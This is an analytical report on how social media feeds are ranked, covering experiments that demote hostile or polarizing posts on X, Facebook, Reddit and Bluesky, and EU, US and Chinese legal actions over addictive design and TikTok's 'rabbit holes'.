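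Five of the seven platforms already used predictions of survey answers in 2024. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4 percent of the variation in actual answers (0.2²).

Surveys are harder to manipulate than likes because the service chooses respondents at random, so a creator can't send fans to fill them in. However, a creator who can inflate predicted likes and watch time may also inflate predicted survey answers that are based on them. Surveys also record what viewers want for themselves. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preference made feeds less angry and less partisan, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers.

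### Predicting whether people come back

Companies care more about retention, which is whether people keep using the service, than about any single click. But if someone is still using an app after six months, nobody can tell which of the thousands of posts they saw was responsible. Cunningham and colleagues explain that estimating the best ranking weights experimentally would take many large, long experiments. Ordinary usage data give more precise estimates, but the estimates are biased because people who comment a lot differ in other ways from those who don't.

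Engineers therefore use substitutes. Workshop participants had found that actions requiring effort or showing intent, such as a long comment, a bookmark or a follow, tend to matter more for retention than quick ones. When YouTube added watch time to its objective in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run.

Another option is to survey viewers. In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked viewers how likely they were to come back to the app for similar posts, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The answers predicted whether people came back the next day better than likes and other engagement did, and better than asking whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests. Using a model that predicts these answers to adjust scores in the last ranking stage improved retention, engagement and content quality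 in a 14-day A/B test.

Next-day return is a weak stand-in for long-term value. People return to habits they would like to break, and when they answer the question, they are predicting their behavior, not approving of it. In the model of impulsive and deliberate choice, a user can keep coming back almost until the day they quit. Creators could also exploit this goal, for example by splitting a story into ten parts so that viewers have to return for the ending.

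### Scoring quality

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer, so the service can compute it once and store it. Even a slow method therefore adds almost nothing to response time. The data come from paid raters, classifiers trained on their ratings, or simple rules. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice, and Facebook has used the amount of traffic a website attracts on its own.

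Creators can imitate whatever a score measures. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly reposted material that had already done well elsewhere. A classifier that evaluates only a post's content would not flag these posts, so platforms also score where a post comes from and whether it is original.

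Quality terms can reduce engagement at first, as YouTube's demotion of trashy videos did. Facebook went further in 2021 by removing all the weight it gave to predicted comments and shares on political posts. If X removed the weight on replies for posts A and B, only likes would count, and A would score 0.05 to B's 0.03. Two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health posts differently from other posts.

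### Penalties and bridging

A penalty for divisive content lowers the score of posts that a classifier labels hostile. Bridging instead rewards posts that people on opposing sides both value. One simple version scores each post by the lower of the two sides' approval rates.

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing politician | 60% | 4% | 32% | 4% |
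| Report on a new hospital | 30% | 28% | 29% | 28% |

Ranking by the average puts the attack first, and ranking by the lower figure puts the hospital first. X uses a related method to choose which of its volunteer fact-checkers' notes to display. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those with a uniform one.

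Bridging requires an estimate of which side each user is on and reactions from both sides. A new post has no reactions yet, so the system must either wait to score it or use a language model to predict them. People can manipulate real reactions by using accounts to pose as members of the other side. A post can also please both sides by attacking a third group. Authors can learn to evade penalties for contempt by expressing it through sarcasm, code words or images that a text classifier misses.

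### Letting users decide

Services can also let users adjust the ranking themselves by muting words, asking to see less of something or blocking accounts. A filter for muted words takes almost no time to run. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use such controls, but that those users' choices agree well with quality scores and surveys. If a service uses these choices to rank everyone's feed, it learns mostly from an unusual minority.

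A control that affects only the user's own feed gives other people little to manipulate. If blocks or reports also lower a post's score for other people, an organized group can use them to suppress someone's posts. Language models may make controls more useful by letting people describe the feed they want in words. Piccardi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, points to two research projects of this kind: Bonsai, a reranking system, and Alexandria, a library of values that users can choose from.

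### Demoting hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of a penalty for divisive content on X, without the company's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* describes their browser extension, which intercepts the For You feed and sends the posts to a server. A language model then checks each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The system flags posts that express at least four of these attitudes, reorders the feed and returns it to the browser. The process adds about three seconds when the user first opens the feed, and participants in the comparison groups had the same delay.

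The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, and 1,256 people completed the study in the summer of 2024. Everyone saw their normal feed for the first three days. Over the next seven, in an experiment with 727 participants, the researchers moved flagged posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In a parallel experiment with 529 participants, they inserted more flagged posts, taken from other participants' feeds. Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after.

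| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Feeling toward the other party, after the study | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while scrolling, 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling, 0 to 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The 95 percent intervals in parentheses both come close to zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone. But two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes chance a poor explanation. About three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience, so few can have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the study.

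Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each shift to about three years of rising polarization in the United States. They measured the effect only one day after the experiment ended, so their results don't show how long it lasts.

The result differs from that of Facebook's 2020 experiment, in which demoting like-minded sources had no measurable effect. One plausible reason is that the Facebook experiment demoted posts, including harmless ones, based on who wrote them, while the extension selected posts based on their content. The platform, year and participants also differed. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith quotes Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker's warning that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

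Accounts differ on how the change affected engagement. In the 2024 version of the paper, people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 percent of posts, compared with 4.96 percent in the comparison group, but neither this nor any other difference in engagement was statistically significant. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. The change therefore seems likely to have reduced engagement slightly.

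The extension left every post available to those who scrolled far enough. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, says in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the team wanted to avoid concerns about censorship. The second experiment raises a different concern because it shows that whoever controls a ranking can also use it to make people like their opponents less.

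### Five rankers on three platforms

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues used a similar extension to test five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the rankers or to a comparison group with the normal ranking. Three of the rankers came from a competition among researchers, and the organizers chose the other two.

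- Uprank Bridging reorders posts and comments by the average of six classifier scores, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic subtracts half a point for each point of manipulative language, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and half a point for each point of toxicity, such as insults and threats.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California.
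- Diverse Approval replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable.
- Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15 percent of the feed.

The subtraction in the second ranker can change which post ranks first. Suppose a furious personal story scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for manipulation and 0.5 for toxicity, while a mild post scores 0.3 for bridging and zero for the other two. The first ranker puts the furious story on top, but the second gives it 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.1 and puts the mild post on top.

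The table shows effects on polarization and experiences in standard deviations, and effects on time in minutes per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experiences | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
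| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| All five, as published | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations overall. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, and roughly half of that change came from people liking their own party less. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

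Support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for it, empathy with opponents, and well-being did not change detectably. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences when asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that posts that challenge people's views can be unpleasant, and that people may miss the posts these rankers displaced. The last explanation is doubtful, because Add News removed nothing and Diverse Approval replaced political posts without a measurable decline.

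Companies presumably tune their feeds to keep people there. If X's ranking were the best possible for this, four other rankings shouldn't all have increased the time people spent on X. However, the published averages for time may not cover all five rankers. On every platform, the published averages for time, likes and other actions almost exactly match the averages for the two Uprank Bridging rankers. A simple average of all five rows gives a change in time of −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. The directions are the same as in the published averages, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

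### How far to trust the result

The 1.5-degree figure is less certain than the index it belongs to. Its standard error is 0.79, so the 95 percent interval is about −0.1 to 3.0, which includes zero. Stray and colleagues compare it to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 degrees measures only the change in warmth toward the other party. The comparable part of the 1.5 degrees is probably below 1 degree.

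Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed the first survey, and only 3,739 (22 percent) answered the last one. Those who left in the first week can't have been reacting to the new rankings, because everyone kept the normal ranking for at least 14 days. Response rates to later surveys were also similar in all groups, so dropouts probably didn't bias the comparison much. But the results come from people willing to keep an extension that slowed down their feeds, and may not hold for others.

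The sample was 62 percent Democratic. This probably matters less, since the fall in polarization was about the same among Democrats and others.

The restriction to desktop computers matters more. Participants averaged only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, while half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. For that half, the experiment changed perhaps a tenth of what they saw on social media. It also couldn't detect whether people who spent less time on Facebook on their computers spent more on their phones.

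### Would a whole platform do better?

Stray and colleagues argue that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the ranking would reach people's phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and creators would adapt to what it rewards.

The argument about phones is the most solid, but the gain may be modest. Participants in the earlier experiment on X had the site open for an average of 44 minutes a day, about five times as long, and stopped seeing nine tenths of the hostile posts, yet their feelings changed by only about 2 degrees. That experiment was much shorter and used a different ranker, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to expect that increasing the dose tenfold would increase the effect as much.

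The argument about creators could support either conclusion. If the classifiers were used across a whole platform, creators would study them, and a propagandist could open every post with a respectful personal story. Stray and colleagues had to remove a classifier for nuance because it mostly measured comment length. On a live platform, it would have rewarded anyone who wrote at length.

Stafford claims in *Another algorithm is possible* that the effects of an algorithmic change are permanent and may compound. One-time measures such as conversations or quizzes reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect fades. A ranking has the advantage that it can continue indefinitely. But the experiment didn't measure what happens after the ranking ends, and its results don't show compounding. A larger effect across a whole platform is plausible, but any estimate of its size is a guess.

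### What outsiders can test

Researchers can now use a browser extension to change a feed with only the user's permission, whereas until recently they usually needed the company's. Piccardi and colleagues have published the code for their extension, so others can test a new ranking on X without building one from scratch.

An extension can't change feeds in phone apps, and it can reorder only the posts that the platform sends, unless the researchers collect others themselves. Language models also slow the feed. Stray and colleagues allowed their rankers half a second, but fetching posts brought the usual wait to one to two seconds. A platform could avoid most of this delay by labeling each post once, when it appears. Finding participants is also expensive. The challenge spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, over 80 percent of it on finding people rather than paying them for surveys.

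*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for studying platforms. Simulations can cover a whole network at little cost, but they depend on assumptions that often can't be tested. Partnerships with companies give researchers access to the real system, but they are rare and the company chooses the partners. Open networks such as Bluesky let outsiders build working parts of the service, including feeds.

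A study in *Nature* used this openness during the 2024 US election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and one showed the newest first. The third demoted posts from people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favored constructive ones.

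The engagement feed showed about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share differently. The third feed showed less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

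The percentages may not apply to X or Meta's platforms, because Bluesky's users lean left and the researchers used an imitation of those platforms' engagement feeds. An open network could still be a good place to test the claim about whole platforms. If enough people agreed, researchers could give one ranking to an entire community whose members read and reply to each other, then measure whether its authors start to write differently.

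## Court cases and regulation of feed ranking

Regulators and courts can demand a company's internal records, which researchers who test feeds with a browser extension can't see. In 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that accused TikTok and Meta of breaking EU law with the design of their feeds. A jury in Los Angeles found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman, and both companies have appealed the verdict.

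### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five of the DSA's duties directly concern ranking.

| Duty | What the company must do | What it doesn't have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 27) | Explain the main ranking parameters in plain language, and why some matter more than others | Publish the weights |
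| Feed without profiling (Article 38) | Offer at least one option that doesn't rely on a profile of the user | Make it the default |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35) | Study each year what harm the ranking may cause, and reduce it effectively | Meet a fixed numerical limit |
| Audit (Article 37) | Pay for a yearly independent audit | Submit every new model |
| Data access (Article 40) | Give approved researchers internal data for studying these risks | Publish the data |

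A company can meet the disclosure duty without revealing much. Post A ranked above post B when likes and replies each had a weight of 1, but below it when the weight for replies was raised to 5. In both cases, the company could write that it considers how likely a user is to like or reply to a post. In the second case, it would also have to explain why replies matter more, but it would not have to disclose that their weight is 5 rather than 3.

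The server must leave out the user's history and embedding to produce a feed without profiling. It can show the newest posts from accounts the user follows, or videos popular in the user's country, much like the fallback lists used when the main model fails. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the personalized feed after they had chosen the one without profiling. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to respect the user's choice permanently. Meta said it would appeal.

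The yearly risk assessment is poorly suited to how often ranking models change. Instagram launches more than 10 models a week, or over 500 between two reports. A company must also assess a new function before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on the risks, but most of these models would probably not meet that condition.

### Addictive design

The European Commission issued its first finding on TikTok's design, a preliminary one, on February 6, 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) cites infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. The Commission alleges that these features put users' brains into "autopilot mode" and that TikTok's risk assessment ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night.

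The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender. TikTok called its findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

On July 10, the European Commission made similar allegations against Meta. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers, and parents need technical knowledge to use the parental controls. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

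Meta rejected the accusations. Its spokesperson told DW that its Teen Accounts let parents block Instagram at night and limit daily use to 15 minutes. These controls address the complaint about time limits for teenagers, but not the demand to change the ranking.

It isn't clear what would satisfy that demand. Meta could add a term for survey answers to the value function, as it has done for Facebook Reels. But in Meta's tests of that change, total engagement rose by 5.2 percent even though the ranking method was less engagement-oriented.

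The legal basis is also in dispute. Slaughter and May, a London law firm that advises companies on the DSA, points out that the act neither defines nor expressly bans addictive design. The firm suggests the Commission is pre-empting the planned Digital Fairness Act, which is supposed to deal with such features. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) also calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable. The objection seems strongest for infinite scroll, which the DSA doesn't mention, and weaker for ranking, because the act lists recommender systems among the things companies must assess and adapt.

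### TikTok's rabbit holes

The European Commission's preliminary findings of November 6, 2026 (press release IP/26/2361) concern the ranking itself. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission alleges that TikTok neither adequately assessed this risk nor effectively reduced it.

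Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". Officials argued that such videos do harm through repetition. They obtained internal documents and data, and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. TikTok can examine the Commission's file, but outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. Test accounts alone wouldn't show how many real users are shown such videos repeatedly, though TikTok's internal data might.

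TikTok tries to break up repetitive feeds with what it calls dispersion. The Commission considers this ineffective, and says that refreshing the feed or tapping "not interested" helps only for a while. A dispersion rule can easily be too weak. For example, a ban on two similar videos in a row would still allow every second video to be about dieting, so someone who watches 200 videos a day could see 100 about dieting.

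TikTok's 2025 risk report doesn't show how well its dispersion rule limits repetitive videos. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the report never states how much repetition TikTok tolerates. TikTok rates the remaining risk as "Medium", based partly on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works.

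According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the changes the Commission wants from TikTok include relying more on what users explicitly ask for, no longer using viewing time as an indicator, making user controls easier to find, and testing the algorithm regularly.

To see why viewing time matters, suppose the value function gives a weight of 1 to the predicted fraction of a video that the user will watch, 1 to a like and −2 to a tap on "not interested".

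| Formula | Diet video | Football video | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With viewing time | 0.80 + 0.05 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.65 | 0.50 + 0.08 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.56 | Diet |
| Without viewing time | 0.05 − 2 × 0.10 = −0.15 | 0.08 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.06 | Football |

The user is ten times as likely to reject the diet video, yet it ranks first as long as the formula counts viewing time. If TikTok removed viewing time from the formula, the model could still use it as a feature. For example, it could predict a like for the next diet video because the user has watched forty others to the end. To stop using viewing time entirely, TikTok would have to remove it from the features and labels too. It would then know very little about people who watch without tapping anything. The feed would also depend more on likes and shares, which may favor extreme posts, as D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment with political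 news suggests.

TikTok told reporters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and "distort our platform's architecture". Dittmer noted on November 16 that the company still had to respond formally.

### What must happen before a fine

TikTok and Meta can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission still believes that a company broke the law, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The fine must reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

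Stanciuc's (2026) article *EU*, for The Next Web, puts Meta's limit at around $12 billion, based on 2025 turnover of roughly $201 billion. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, doesn't publish its turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance hoped for up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put its limit at about $11 billion.

A company can also end a case by promising changes that then become legally binding. TikTok did this in December 2025 in the advertising part of its case, according to Slaughter and May. If it did the same for ranking, the Commission would have to decide how to check that TikTok was keeping its promise when the ranking model changes every day.

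The Commission is still investigating whether Facebook and Instagram also create rabbit holes. In a further preliminary finding on July 24, it said that TikTok doesn't make minors' accounts safe enough. According to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), one complaint is that the For You feed can recommend public posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user.

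### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in Los Angeles was a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that the addiction had worsened her mental health problems. In March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

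Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people post, which made it hard for the plaintiff's lawyers to challenge the choice of posts directly. They concentrated instead on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the companies repeatedly objected that the questions were straying into content. The jury could find these features negligent without deciding whether ranking by engagement is negligent, because a feed that shows the newest posts first can also scroll endlessly.

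Meta argues that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Under California law, however, a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause. Experiments that find no average effect on well-being don't refute KGM's claim, because an average over thousands of adults can't show what happened to one child. Her case also doesn't show how common such harm is, because it concerns only one person.

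One of YouTube's core arguments at trial was that it isn't a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In early June, trial judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which Law360 also covered in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 and YouTube on July 13. Both companies were to set out their arguments in later filings.

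An award of $6 million is tiny for a company of Meta's size, about 16 minutes of its 2025 revenue. But thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won that amount, the total would be $12 billion, as much as the largest fine the EU could impose on Meta.

### Whether a ranking is speech

The companies also claim that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers how they select and arrange posts. Kuhl rejected this defense against the negligence claims in 2023, before the trial, and the companies will probably raise it again on appeal.

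In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a feed that follows the platform's own content standards as protected expression. It expressly left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. Most feeds both follow the platform's standards and respond to user behavior. At X, for example, people chose the weight of −234 that a user's report carries in ranking, but the model learns from users' behavior how likely a report is.

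Free speech is a risky defense for platforms, because a company that calls its ranking its own speech may be liable for it. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a choking challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. A federal appeals court ruled that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect them. Another appeals court reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), treating the use of an algorithm to arrange posts as ordinary publishing, which Section 230 does protect. Whether someone in the United States can sue over a ranking therefore depends partly on where they file the case.

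### Personalized feeds for minors

New York and California have passed laws that address feed ranking more directly than the Los Angeles lawsuit did. Under these laws, a platform needs a parent's consent to show a minor a feed that selects or orders posts using information about the minor or the minor's device. Exceptions include posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow and search results.

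New York passed its law in 2024, but it does not take effect until 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. The attorney general proposed rules in September 2025.

The technology trade group NetChoice challenged California's law. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let the restriction on feeds stand and blocked only a rule about hiding like counts from minors. It reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so a trade group couldn't argue the point for all its members. Meta, Google and TikTok each filed their own lawsuits that November. Judges may now have to examine the companies' actual value functions, which the companies have rarely shown anyone. Starting January 1, 2027, California's law also requires platforms to work out which users are minors. Before that date, platforms only have to act if they know a user is a minor.

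Under these definitions, a platform could still show minors a chronological feed of followed accounts. It could also demote violent posts for all users, since this requires no information about the individual. Such a feed would stop a sad teenager's viewing history from bringing more sad videos, but its posts wouldn't necessarily be better. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the chronological feed had fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources.

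The EU may choose a milder rule. Martin reports that the proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Taken literally, that would allow a value function made up of 99 percent engagement and 1 percent survey answers. Many governments prefer to keep children off the platforms altogether. Britain has announced plans to ban social media for under-16s, and Dittmer complains that a majority of EU countries have turned to similar bans, which leave the ranking unchanged for everyone else.

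### China's rules

China has had rules specifically for recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Platforms must let users turn off personalized recommendations and delete the keywords that describe their interests, and may not build models that induce addiction. The rules also encourage platforms to break up repetitive content, which TikTok's dispersion aims to do.

Some of this resembles the DSA, but the Chinese rules also help the state control information. They require platforms to promote "mainstream" values, and services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government. Fines under the algorithm rules are capped at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the authorities can also suspend a service's updates. Companies in China probably fear that power, and the government's wider influence over them, more than the fines.

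### Whether the rules cover a broken feed

The Commission's cases concern systems that work as their designers intended. It is much less clear what the law requires when a system breaks, as Facebook's demotions did before the DSA applied.

The DSA covers risks from the "design or functioning" of a service, and a demotion that has stopped working arguably falls under functioning. But the act doesn't require a company to report such a fault when it happens. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, requires social networks to report significant incidents, including severe disruptions of service. An empty feed might qualify, but a feed that arrives on time without its demotions probably wouldn't. Facebook took five months to fix its fault after the first alarm, so a similar fault today could begin after one yearly risk report and end before the next.

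The evidence in those reports may not reveal a fault either. If TikTok's dispersion stopped working, the number of removed videos wouldn't change, and the figure behind the "Medium" rating would look as good as before. Isola argues that companies should measure how often and for how long users get a run of similar videos that are harmful because of the repetition. If companies measured this continuously, it would also alert engineers to faults. The regular testing the Commission wants from TikTok could do the same if TikTok tests the live feed and not just new models before release.

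The DSA also generally requires a platform that demotes a post for breaking its rules to tell the person who posted it and send a record to a public database. These records cover the posts the platform meant to demote, which outside researchers would have needed to know to detect Facebook's failure. The public records don't identify individual posts, so researchers would have to request internal data to match them with views. They could then check whether demoted posts really received fewer views.

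The state laws on minors' feeds could apply more directly to some faults. For example, a platform with 2 million minors in New York might fail to retrieve the ages of 1 in 1,000 of them, and its software might treat those users as adults by default. The platform would then unintentionally show 2,000 minors a personalized feed that the law forbids. At up to $5,000 per violation, the penalty could reach $10 million if a court counted each child as one violation. Engineers would have a strong reason to treat users of unknown age as minors.

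A lawsuit over a broken demotion would be much harder to win. A company can be negligent in monitoring a system as well as in designing it. But the plaintiff would have to show that the fault affected their own feed and caused an injury, and users can rarely tell that a demotion has failed. The harm would also come from particular posts by other people, so Section 230 would be a stronger defense than it was in Los Angeles.

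Companies sometimes deliberately withhold a safety measure from some users. Martin describes the case of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022 after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. In August 2026, US senators demanded answers from the company.

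Companies need control groups to measure slow effects, but users in the control group for a safety feature are no better protected than if the feature had failed. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), so a 10 percent control group would contain 17 million people. A 1 percent group would contain 1.7 million, which is still enough to measure most effects. The company could also exclude minors and end the test as soon as the benefit is clear.
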